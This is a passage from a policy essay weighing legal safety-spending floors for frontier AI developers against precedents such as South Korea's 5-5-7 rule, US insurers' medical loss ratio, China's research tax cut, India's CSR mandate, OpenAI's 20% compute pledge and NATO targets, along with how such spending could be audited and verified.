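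No published study seems to have isolated the fund's effect on accidents or on total safety spending. This is unfortunate because the fund is the only one of the five rules that takes a share of revenue for safety. The data for such a study may exist, since local emergency departments must include the sums in their regular statistics.

Companies must also use the fund first to meet legal safety standards and to fix problems that inspectors have found. AI regulators, by contrast, would be requiring the spending before they had agreed on most of the standards.

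### A security budget in South Korea

South Korea based its rule on a budget instead of revenue. In 2011, after a cyberattack crippled the systems of Nonghyup, a large bank, financial regulators adopted the 5-5-7 rule. At least 5% of a financial company's staff had to work in technology, at least 5% of the technology staff had to work in security, and at least 7% of the technology budget had to go to security.

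Regulators later moved away from detailed requirements. In December 2022, Asia Business Daily reported a plan to put broad security goals into law, abolish many detailed provisions and hold companies responsible after something went wrong. Regulators hoped companies would build their own security systems and report important matters to their boards. A revision in February 2025 cut 293 detailed conduct rules to 166, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

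Six months later, when the 5-5-7 minimums no longer applied, hackers broke into Lotte Card, a credit card company, and took a large volume of customers' credit information. Spending figures give little reason to blame the breach on the removal of the minimums, because companies were still spending close to the old minimum. In June 2026, Asia Business Daily put security at around 6–7% of technology budgets in South Korea's financial sector, about half the share at large American institutions such as JP Morgan.

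Spending 7% may have become a habit, or companies might have spent that much anyway. Without figures from before 2011 and a comparison group, nobody can tell. The data are also patchy. *To Avoid Another Lotte Card Incident*, an article on the news site Bizhankook, compared financial companies' security spending after the breach using figures the companies had disclosed voluntarily.

The government responded to the breach mainly with penalties. In September 2025, regulators decided to fine companies separately for each security duty they broke, instead of once per case, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Institutions Without Proper Cybersecurity Measures to Face Higher Fines*. In July 2026, they fined Lotte Card 5 billion won and suspended part of its business for a month and a half. The sanction notice, *제재내용 공개안* (2026), cites failings in the company's security measures over more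 than two years and lists penalties for individual staff. An amended data-protection law, due to take effect in September 2026, allows fines of up to 10% of revenue for serious breaches, according to Herald Business.

Hackers continued to breach financial companies, getting into 37 between late September and early November 2026, and regulators began inspecting about 580, as 류 (2026) reported in *이억원 금융위원장 “금융사 CEO, 비상대응반 즉시 꾸려라”…580곳 보안 전수점검 극약처방*. Under rules proposed that month, large companies would check for weaknesses twice a year, and every financial company would list its systems and put someone in charge of them. *대형 금융사 보안 취약점 점검 연 2회로…IT자산 관리 의무화* (이, 2026) mentions no minimum security budget among the proposals.

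The list of systems is needed because attackers using AI look for neglected systems at the edge of a network. This is a problem for any rule that counts security spending, since a company can spend 7% or 15% of its technology budget on security and still leave one forgotten server open. AI developers face the same problem when they protect their models from theft. A minimum budget can pay for good security, but someone still has to check where the weak points are.

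### Higher costs in American health insurance

The American rule has much better evidence behind it. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, sets a minimum for the medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers spend on medical claims and improving care. The minimum is 80% in the markets for individuals and small groups and 85% for large groups. The rule took effect in 2011 and applies separately to each insurer's business in each state and market.

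An insurer that falls short of the required share pays the difference to its customers. If the requirement is 80% and an insurer collects $100 in premiums but spends $79 on claims, it owes them $1. Insurers paid more than $1 billion in rebates for 2011 and another $1.8 billion over the next four years. This is a good way to enforce the rule because the shortfall determines the payment and customers have a reason to want it.

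Lawmakers hoped the rule would lower premiums. *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018; journal version 2019) tested this with insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013. It compared insurers whose past ratios were below the minimum with insurers that already complied. If both groups faced the same general changes in health care, the difference in how their costs changed after 2010 should show the rule's effect.

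In the individual market, the rule raised the affected insurers' ratios by about 7 percentage points, almost enough to close their average gap of 8 points. The insurers raised their ratios mostly by spending more on claims, which rose by about 7% per customer on average and by about 11% by 2013. Premiums fell slightly at first but showed no clear change by the third year. In the group market, where most insurers were closer to the minimum, claims rose by about 2%, though this estimate is imprecise.

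If the insurer with $79 in claims bargained harder with hospitals and cut its claims to $77, it would keep the $2 without the rule. With the rule, it would have to pay the $2 to customers and still bear the cost of the bargaining. If its claims rose to $80 instead, it would lose nothing, because it would otherwise have paid the extra dollar as a rebate.

It is less clear whether patients got better care. Insurers may have offered more generous cover or done less to hold down prices, and Cicala and colleagues could not tell which. Spending on programmes to improve care, such as preventing hospital errors, rose by an estimated 12%, but the margin of error includes no change. These programmes cost only about 1% of premiums. The study therefore shows that a spending floor can raise spending sharply, but not that the extra money improved anything.

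Insurers relabelled little of their office costs as "quality improvement", though they could have done so with some of them. Their adjustments to raw claims added only about 2 percentage points more at companies that would otherwise owe a rebate than at other companies. Administrative costs also fell by far more than quality spending rose. Most of the qualifying money went to doctors and hospitals, who know how much they received.

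An AI developer would have a similar incentive to overspend. Suppose it had to spend $815 million on safety and its engineers found a way to do the same work for $600 million. It would still have to spend the other $215 million on safety. This could be what supporters want, if the money paid for more research. But the developer would have little reason to save money on its existing work, and might run small experiments on far more chips than they needed. If every developer had to expand its safety team at once, some of the money would probably also go to higher pay for the same researchers.

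### Relabelled research in China

China's research tax cut can be used to measure how much reported research spending is real. The InnoCom programme lets qualifying high-technology companies pay profit tax at 15% instead of the normal 25%. Since 2008, companies with sales below 50 million yuan have had to spend at least 6% of sales on research to qualify. The minimum is 4% for companies with sales between 50 million and 200 million yuan, and 3% for those with higher sales. Companies must also meet conditions on their products and staff, and pass a special audit.

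A company gets the whole tax cut when it reaches the threshold, so the last bit of spending needed to get there is very valuable. A hypothetical company with sales of 300 million yuan and profit of 30 million might spend 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales, on research. Spending another 1.5 million would bring it to the 3% threshold and save it about 3 million in tax, more than the added research cost. If it instead relabelled 1.5 million of travel and office costs as research, it would save the same 3 million without doing any more research.

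Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. They found large clusters of companies just above the threshold for their size and none at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had little use for the programme before a 2008 tax reform, and they began to cluster at 3% only afterwards. This pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the tax cut.

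Among companies near the thresholds, the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25% for large companies, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones. It was harder to find out how much of this increase was real. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as travel, office equipment and administrative salaries. If companies were only relabelling these other costs as research, other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold.

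Reported non-research spending fell by 0.8% of sales at large companies, about a quarter of the research share they needed. It fell by 1.3% at medium companies and 1.4% at small ones. A drop like this doesn't prove relabelling at any particular company, since a manager could cut the travel budget to pay for a laboratory, or start to count research that the company had previously overlooked.

Chen and colleagues then built a model in which companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs as research, and fitted it to the tax data. The model implies that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled, and that doubling real research would raise a company's productivity by about 9%. So the programme did increase research, but by less than companies reported.

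A company could also have reached its threshold by understating sales, but companies do not seem to have done this, since reported sales show no sudden drop at the threshold. Sales are hard to fake because customers and suppliers have their own tax invoices, and managers may want to report high sales because others judge them by that figure. Qualifying spending was easier to manipulate because a company could move a cost between neighbouring lines in its own books.

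In this respect AI developers are much more like Chinese manufacturers than American insurers, because safety and capability research share engineers and chips, and no outside party bills developers separately for safety work, as hospitals bill insurers for care. Developers also have more freedom than these manufacturers to reduce the revenue a rule would count, by routing sales through affiliates or bundling products. Regulators could therefore have trouble measuring both a developer's revenue and how much it spends on safety.

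The way a government rewards or requires spending can affect how much companies relabel. In the model, a tax credit for every yuan of research works better than a threshold when relabelling is difficult, but a threshold may work better when relabelling is easy, because fewer companies claim the benefit and auditors can examine each one more closely. This counts somewhat against a broad tax credit like the one ARI proposed, and in favour of a rule that covers a handful of frontier developers.

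### India's floor becomes a ceiling

A spending floor can also lower spending by companies that were already above it, and India is the clearest case. These companies may treat the legal percentage as the right amount and cut back.

The Companies Act of 2013 required large or profitable companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). It applied to any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees, about $770,000 at the time, and to others with high sales or net worth. Approved causes ranged from schools and health to the arts, but spending that was part of a company's normal business did not count.

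India at first let a company spend less than 2% if it explained why. A company that neither spent the 2% nor gave an explanation was fined only 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after that. Since 2021, companies have had to transfer unspent money to designated funds or accounts.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016; journal version 2018) studied the original version of the law. The share of covered companies reporting any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points compared with companies outside the law. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, because most companies had not previously needed to report such spending. But spending also rose among companies with spending figures for the whole period.

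The largest companies had to disclose their spending before the rule began. Among the 55 of the top 100 with complete figures, those below 2% raised their spending towards it, while those above cut back towards it.

| Large Indian companies | Share of profit before | Share of profit after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 that spent less than 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
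| 10 that spent 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending rose by about 16%, but cuts by the ten high spenders cancelled 40% of the increase from the other 45 companies. The cuts had such a large effect because those ten companies had provided more than half of the money before the rule.

Ten companies over two years is thin evidence, and there was no comparison group because the rule covered every large company. High spenders might also have cut back only because the previous year was unusually generous. Dharmapala and Khanna checked for this and found that companies spending between 1% and 2% raised their spending, whereas a drift back to the average of about 1% would have lowered it. A large cluster of companies also appeared at exactly 2%.

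One explanation is that generous companies were spending to build a reputation. If good companies spend 4% and others spend nothing, customers can tell them apart. Once everyone must spend 2%, a good company might have to spend 8% to stand out as clearly, and may decide it isn't worth the money. Managers may also have treated 2% as an official target, or lost some of their own desire to give once the law required it. *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (Columbia Business School, 2022) quotes an executive who complained that giving had been a reputation builder and was now "just about legal compliance".

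Later research supports the reputation explanation. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies that had voluntarily engaged in CSR cut it after the rule and spent more on advertising. The size of the cut is uncertain. Columbia Business School's summary of an earlier version puts it at 33% for companies that had spent more than 2%, but the school had reported a 67% fall from a still earlier draft.

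According to the summary, total CSR spending also fell, which conflicts with the increase at the 55 large companies. The figures for those 55 cover only the first year, while the later study follows companies for longer, so both results could be accurate for their own samples. Both studies support the claim that companies that had voluntarily spent a lot cut back, and this claim is much more reliable than any about total spending.

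Many companies spent less than the 2% set by India's rule. Of 53 large companies with usable data, about a third reached that level in the first year. Almost all the others gave reasons, but these were often weak, such as the difficulty of finding worthy causes in time. *Beyond disclosure*, a 2023 paper on the rule, warns that companies could also comply only in form, for instance by sending money through opaque channels that benefit their managers or by funding government projects to win political favour.

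Companies that spend more than a legal minimum don't always cut back to it. American insurers that already exceeded theirs barely changed the share they spent, perhaps because the money went to medical bills rather than to improving their reputations. Some safety spending at AI developers keeps products usable, which gives developers a reason to continue it whatever the law requires. Other safety spending attracts customers and employees who care about safety, and this part could shrink if every developer could advertise that it met the legal standard.

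### What a 5% floor could do to three AI developers

Together, the ceiling effect and relabelling can cancel the benefit of a low spending floor. Suppose three AI developers each have a research budget of $10 billion. The most careful spends 8% of it on safety, another spends 3% and the third spends 1%, for a total of $1.2 billion. A new law then requires each to spend at least 5%.

| What the developers do | Real safety spending |
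|---|---|
| No law | $1.2 billion |
| The two low spenders rise to 5%, and the careful one stays at 8% | $1.8 billion |
| All three spend exactly 5% | $1.5 billion |
| All three report 5%, but the two low spenders relabel 24.2% of it | About $1.26 billion |

All three developers in the last row comply on paper, but the law has added only about $58 million in safety spending, less than a tenth of the $600 million its supporters might have expected. It has also shifted spending from the most careful developer to the two that cared least about safety.

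A 25% floor would be much less exposed to the ceiling effect, because none of the three developers spends close to that now. Together they would report $7.5 billion. If they relabelled 24.2% of it, about $5.7 billion would be real safety spending, and even if they relabelled three quarters, real spending would still be higher than before the law. The ceiling effect is a reason to worry about the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a floor near 5%, since a trial at that level might give the more careful developers a reason to cut back before the rate rises.

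The 24.2% figure may be too low for AI. The Chinese tax cut was voluntary, and between 50% and 64% of the large companies that could have reached the threshold stayed below it. A compulsory rule would also bind the companies that least wanted to do the research, which would have the most reason to relabel. A developer that had to go from 1% to 25% would face far more pressure to relabel than a manufacturer going from 2.5% to 3%.

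A spending-share law for frontier AI would be easier to monitor than these precedents because it would cover few companies. Chinese officials had to watch thousands of manufacturers, and India's rule covered every company with at least a modest profit. A regulator of frontier AI could keep auditors inside each developer all year and compare its safety spending with what it spent before the law. The developer would then find it much harder to hide a sudden fall in ordinary product costs, like the drop in administrative expenses in China.

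## Deciding what counts as safety and checking it

An auditor inside an AI developer could count chip-hours and salaries right away, but would need a definition of safety to decide which ones qualify as safety spending. The definition is hard to write because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful.

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that researchers first developed the method to make AI safer, but that it also makes models more helpful to users. A developer could honestly describe the same training run as safety work to a regulator and as product work to its investors.

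Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one of them, or 39%, were about better ways to use human feedback. If a regulator classed those papers as capability research, only 49 would count as safety research. The three companies published nothing in that period on controlling models that a developer doesn't trust, and only one paper on building small misaligned models to test safety methods. If the definition of safety included work on human feedback, companies could meet a spending requirement with commercially useful research and continue to neglect other safety work.

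Security spending has a similar problem. Developers would protect their models for commercial reasons anyway, and some of the budget goes to ordinary work such as securing customers' passwords.

The choice that most affects a developer's safety share may be whether to count safeguard classifiers, which are models that check customers' requests for misuse. In Dean and Larsen's example of how a developer uses its compute, 4% goes to research with little effect on capability and another 4% to these classifiers, so counting them raises the safety share from 4% to 8%. In their example of a company that has slowed down, each category takes 11%, so the share is either 11% or 22%. Classifiers also use more compute as customers send more requests. If they count as safety, a growing business could report more safety spending each year without doing any more research.

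The overlap between safety and capability affects the case for a fixed safety share as well as the accounting. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

### Six budget items under two definitions

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on AI development, and its budget includes the six items below. The narrow definition covers only research and testing that aim to prevent serious harm and have little effect on capability. The broad one covers anything that makes a model safer, more secure or more reliable.

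| Invented budget item | Cost | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a model's inner workings | $200 million | Yes | Yes |
| Testing whether a model can help build a weapon | $150 million | Yes | Yes |
| Training with human feedback | $900 million | No | Yes |
| Running filters on customers' requests | $400 million | No | Yes |
| Protecting models from theft | $350 million | No | Yes |
| Making a coding assistant less prone to mistakes | $500 million | No | Yes |
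| **Share of the $10 billion** | | **3.5%** | **25%** |

The developer would miss even a 5% floor under the narrow definition but would already meet a 25% floor under the broad one. The figures are invented, so the exact gap is only illustrative. But a developer could realistically have large expenses that may or may not count as safety, because training and serving models take far more chips than most safety research does.

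A law could define safety work by its purpose or by its effect. A definition based on purpose is easy to write into a law but relies on engineers to report why they did the work. Dean and Larsen use effect, counting compute as capability research if the work it is used for improves capability at all, even if that work also makes the model safer.

Westover and Sheffield note that the most robust definition of capability research would include everything an AI company does. They add exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development, and suggest dropping one or both if they prove too hard to judge. Dropping the safety exception would work for a cap on capability research but not for a minimum on safety research, because no company could comply if no work counted as safety.

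Definitions written to slow AI down can also be too broad for a safety floor. IFP, an American think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move resources elsewhere once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, including to serving customers and building new applications. That may be a sensible way to slow the research, but a safety floor that used the same definition would count ordinary product work as safety spending.

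A closed list would probably work best. It could cover research into models' inner workings, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for controlling models that may be misaligned. Security could have its own minimum so that it didn't crowd out research. Companies could report spending on filters and human feedback without counting it toward the required share. The invented developer would then need to spend another $2.15 billion on listed work to reach 25%. But a list excludes some useful work and goes out of date, so a regulator would have to revise it often, and companies would lobby over its contents.

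### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote to this problem 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". This is probably the best-known spending share that an AI developer has set for itself, and people soon disagreed about what it meant.

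OpenAI's promise covered 20% of the compute it had secured "to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. This limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported the promise as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", under a headline about a fifth of the company's computing power.

The timing was also unclear. Someone familiar with the team's work said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table shows how much compute each reading would provide if OpenAI had started with 100 units a year and doubled its supply annually, for a total of 1,500 units over the four years.

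| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 supply each year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 supply each year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 supply for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading provides fifteen times as much as the least generous. OpenAI has since made far larger commitments, which *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* puts at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. A share of what the company had in 2023 would therefore now be a tiny part of its plans.

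Kahn's six sources all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's allocation came from the company's normal budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had said publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

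In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, a group of senators then asked the company what steps it would take to provide the 20% or, failing that, what percentage it was providing. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

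The original announcement gives Altman some support, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the compute to a single problem, aligning superintelligent AI, and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Altman's version was much broader. If "safety efforts" included filters and human feedback, OpenAI might have met the target with work it was already doing.

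OpenAI does not seem to have published figures that would show whether it is keeping its promise. The four years run until July 2027, so if the company meant to provide most of the compute at the end, it has not yet broken the promise as worded.

A law could avoid most of this confusion by specifying whether the base grows, setting a minimum for each year, listing the work that qualifies, and stating whether existing work counts. Better wording would not have got the team its chips, however, because the executives who divided the compute each quarter were also the only people who could enforce the pledge. A binding rule needs someone outside the company to check the division while there is still time to change it.

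### What a financial audit can show

The simplest way to check whether developers spent the required share would be to extend the financial audit that large companies already undergo. An auditor compares a sample of recorded sales and costs with contracts, invoices, bank records and payroll, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain errors large enough to matter.

This works well for revenue, but the law would still have to choose one definition for every company. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. Investors had raised OpenAI's figure to compare it with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't. At 5%, OpenAI would have to spend about $2.5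 billion on safety using the lower figure and $3.5 billion using the higher one.

Safety spending is much harder to audit. An accountant can confirm that a company paid an engineer $600,000, but the payslip doesn't show what the engineer worked on. The company would have to keep timesheets, and the accountant could check that they added up but couldn't judge whether an experiment counted as safety work. Chinese manufacturers had to pass a special audit to get their research tax cut, yet about a quarter of the research spending they reported was other spending they had relabelled.

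A company that owns its chips must also decide what to charge its safety team for using them. Suppose the team uses 100 million chip-hours, which cost the company $2 each to provide but could sell for $4. The company's safety spending is $200 million at cost or $400 million at the market price. Both figures are defensible, so lawmakers would have to choose one.

Financial audits also allow errors that would be large relative to a safety spending requirement. Auditors commonly ignore mistakes below about 0.5–1% of revenue, which is $250–500 million for a developer with $50 billion in sales. If the law required developers to spend 5% of revenue on safety, mistakes of that size would equal 10–20% of the required amount. The law would therefore need to require a separate statement of safety spending, audited with a much lower tolerance for error.

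### Auditing compute

Chips, unlike engineers, can log their activity automatically. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step audit that starts from these logs.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job, including who ran it, when, and on which type of chip. For research jobs it also keeps the code and data. When an AI agent starts a job, the log identifies the agent, so an auditor can follow a chain of work back to its source.
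2. **Classification.** AI tools and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capability projects, which it picks at random in proportion to the compute they use.
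4. **Outside verification.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample is a good idea because it is cheap and hard to prepare for. If a share m of the reported safety compute is really something else, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects comes from that share is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰

If a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, the chance of detecting it is 96%. If only a hundredth is, the chance is 26% for one report but above 99% over a year of fortnightly reports. These figures assume that the draw is random and that someone reading the description would recognise the project as mislabelled. The second assumption is weaker because so much research serves safety and other purposes at once.

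Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to check separately that the visible compute follows the claimed split and that no compute is hidden. Hidden compute also distorts a safety floor by shrinking the total used to calculate the safety share. If a company has 120 units of compute, declares 100 and uses 25 for safety, it reports 25% when the true share is about 21%.

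Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even when a company has strong reasons to mislead, though they are "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal. If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, the error would matter little in their illustration, which caps capability research at 20%. The true share might be 26%, still far below the 66% they assume without a limit.

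The same error would make a low safety floor useless. A company that reported 5% might be doing no safety research, while one that reported 25% might have a true share of 19%. The trial floor near 5% that the AI Futures Project suggests would therefore be the hardest to audit.

Dean and Larsen worry about executives who lie and about staff who act without their leaders' knowledge. The figures can also be wrong without anyone lying, for example if every research team gives itself the benefit of the doubt. They are most concerned about work on outside compute that the log doesn't cover and about mislabeled capability research. In the legal part of their remedy, companies would first publish the figures under SB 53, California's existing frontier AI law, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties. Directors who could be liable for a false figure would then have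 a reason to check their own staff.

Counting chip-hours also misses that some valuable research needs little compute. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A developer with a million such chips would use less than a thousandth of 1% of its compute on work of that size. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which seems too lax given this estimate. But Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer still needs a lot of compute to find out which are worth using.

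Verification therefore requires people as well as logs. The United States has stationed inspectors full-time at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests something similar for AI companies. Scher also proposes signed statements from several employees in different divisions, rewards for whistleblowers, and AI tools that read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets.

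The auditors also have to be independent, and that costs money. California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). When the evaluation group METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it used about $400,000 worth of AI model access, which OpenAI paid for. An auditor that relies on a company's voluntary funding is in a poor position to fail that company. A small levy on all developers could pay for the audits instead.

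### Publishing the work instead

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the safety compute, so that regulators don't have to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute for capability research would have little reason to do so, because it would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor.

By default, the company would publish all results and code from the safety compute. Regulators could approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company published any progress on capability.

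Requiring developers to publish what they find reduces the private benefit, but by less than it first appears to. Suppose a developer that spends $5 billion a year on training uses its safety compute to find a way to cut that cost by 10%. After publication its rivals save money too, so it gains no lead, but it still saves $500 million a year. Since the law requires it to use the compute either way, the company will compare that saving with the commercial return on safety research, which may be close to nothing. It could also use a discovery for months before publishing, unless the law set a deadline.

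The AI Futures Project expects safety research to produce some capability progress. It estimates that safety research using 25% of a company's compute would advance capability as much as capability research using 5%. Its plan leaves companies only 5% for capability research, so the safety research would double the compute effectively going to capability.

Requiring publication also makes some safety research less useful. A company may refuse to run experiments on its newest models and production code if the results could expose how they work. Its researchers would then study older or simpler systems and might miss problems that appear only in the strongest ones. If auditors grant more exceptions to avoid this, they must decide which details reveal capability progress, which is the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to replace.

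Some safety work is riskier to publish than other work. Delaney and colleagues consider research into models' inner workings relatively safe to publish, but warn that some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers to get past the defences. Detailed tests of whether a model can help build a weapon raise similar concerns, and a company can't publish its security arrangements at all. A strict rule requiring publication would steer money away from this work, however valuable it was.

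Foreign developers could also read the published research. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models and algorithms to copy or steal. Publishing capability discoveries would partly undo that slowdown, though publishing safety methods could make Chinese models safer too.

As an alternative, the group suggests keeping the safety work private and having auditors estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights in it. The regulator would then adjust the floor to match. This protects secrets but relies heavily on the auditors' judgement. A mixed rule seems better than either option. Companies would publish by default, and unpublished work could count towards only a limited part of the floor, say a fifth. The auditors could then concentrate on the unpublished work.

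### What a foreign government could check

A domestic regulator can demand records, place auditors inside a company, question its staff and fine it for lying. A foreign government can do none of this without an agreement, and can't be sure the other country's regulator is trying very hard.

| Figure to check | Domestic regulator | Foreign government without inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Good, from tax and audit records | Fair for listed companies, poor for private ones and state bodies |
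| Money spent on safety | Weak without job records | Very weak |
| Total compute | Good, from purchases and site visits | Fair, from satellites, power use and chip sales |
| Share of compute used for safety | Fair, from logs and resident auditors | Very weak, apart from published research |

Spending is especially hard to compare across borders. A government can subsidise a laboratory's electricity, lend it staff, or pay for its chips through another ministry, and the laboratory's reported budget will then understate the resources it uses. Governments had the same problem when they tried to compare military budgets. Compute is harder to hide because it needs buildings, chips and a great deal of power. As Scher points out, data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace.

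But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a partial solution. A sensor outside a chip measures the electric current it draws, and software compares the pattern with the work the operator has declared. In tests, the method detected nearly all undeclared training, including training the operator had tried to disguise. It depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. It also can't show why a company is training a model, which a safety floor depends on, because it only distinguishes training a model from running one.

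The tools for verifying AI workloads are generally not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Checking a safety share is harder still, because the data centres would stay open and inspectors would have to distinguish safety work from other legal work.

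Published research is the only evidence that a foreign government could examine without entering the country. Its scientists could read the code, repeat some of the experiments and estimate how much compute they needed. If a developer claimed to use a quarter of its compute for safety but published work that needed only a hundredth, the foreign government would have good reason to question the claim. This is a stronger argument for the publication requirement than the one about private gain, though it works only if both governments publish.

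Within one country, revenue is the easiest total to verify, but compute logs are better evidence of how much goes to safety. Between rival governments, compute is the better measure of both the total and the safety share. Even then, each side could confirm roughly how many chips the other had long before it could confirm what share of them was used for safety work. To check that share, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors see records of their most secret AI research.

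## When governments promise a share of national income

Governments have set one another spending targets as percentages for more than fifty years, with much less inspection than an AI rule would need. The two best known are the United Nations target for foreign aid and the defence target of NATO, a military alliance of 32 North American and European countries. Both are shares of national income. NATO uses gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, while the UN uses gross national income, which adjusts GDP for income that crosses borders.

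Governments pay no fine for missing either target. Most NATO members met theirs in 2025, eleven years after their leaders adopted it, while aid donors as a group give little more than a third of the UN target.

### NATO's 2% and 5% targets

According to NATO (2026), defence ministers first agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence. National leaders committed to it at a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They also agreed to spend at least 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment and the research behind it, so members could not meet both targets with salaries and pensions alone.

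The table shows how many members were at or above 2% each year. It leaves out Iceland, which has no armed forces. The numbers through 2024 come from country figures in NATO (2025), and the last number comes from revised data in Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026).

| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
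| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The jump to eight in 2020 was due in large part to the pandemic. European members and Canada raised their combined spending by 4.8% after inflation, but it rose by about 12% as a share of GDP because their economies shrank. Lithuania's share then fell from 2.05% to 1.95% in 2021, even though it spent slightly more than the year before. An AI developer with fast-growing revenue could likewise miss a target in a year when it increased its safety work.

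Early figures have also been too high. In 2024 NATO estimated that 23 members would reach 2% that year, but a year later it lowered the estimate to 18. In March 2026 its secretary general wrote that every member had reported at least 2% for 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada's defence spending* (2026). By July, revised figures showed that three had fallen short, with Albania at 1.48%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Czechia at 1.86%. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, explains that the revision replaced spending plans with data on actual spending.

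All three had been among ten countries that first reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05%, according to a list compiled by the German broadcaster DW. Chinese manufacturers similarly clustered just above their research thresholds. There is less sign here of what happened in India, where high spenders cut back towards the legal minimum. Greece, Britain and the United States were the only members above 2% in 2014, and they have stayed above it, although the American share has fallen.

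At a summit in The Hague in 2025, leaders adopted a much higher target of 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, such as troops and weapons. Up to 1.5% can go to broader security, which includes protecting computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and building up the arms industry. Each government must submit annual plans for reaching the 3.5%, and members will review progress in 2029.

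In July 2026, NATO expected Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece to pass 3.5% that year. European members and Canada together were at 2.53%.

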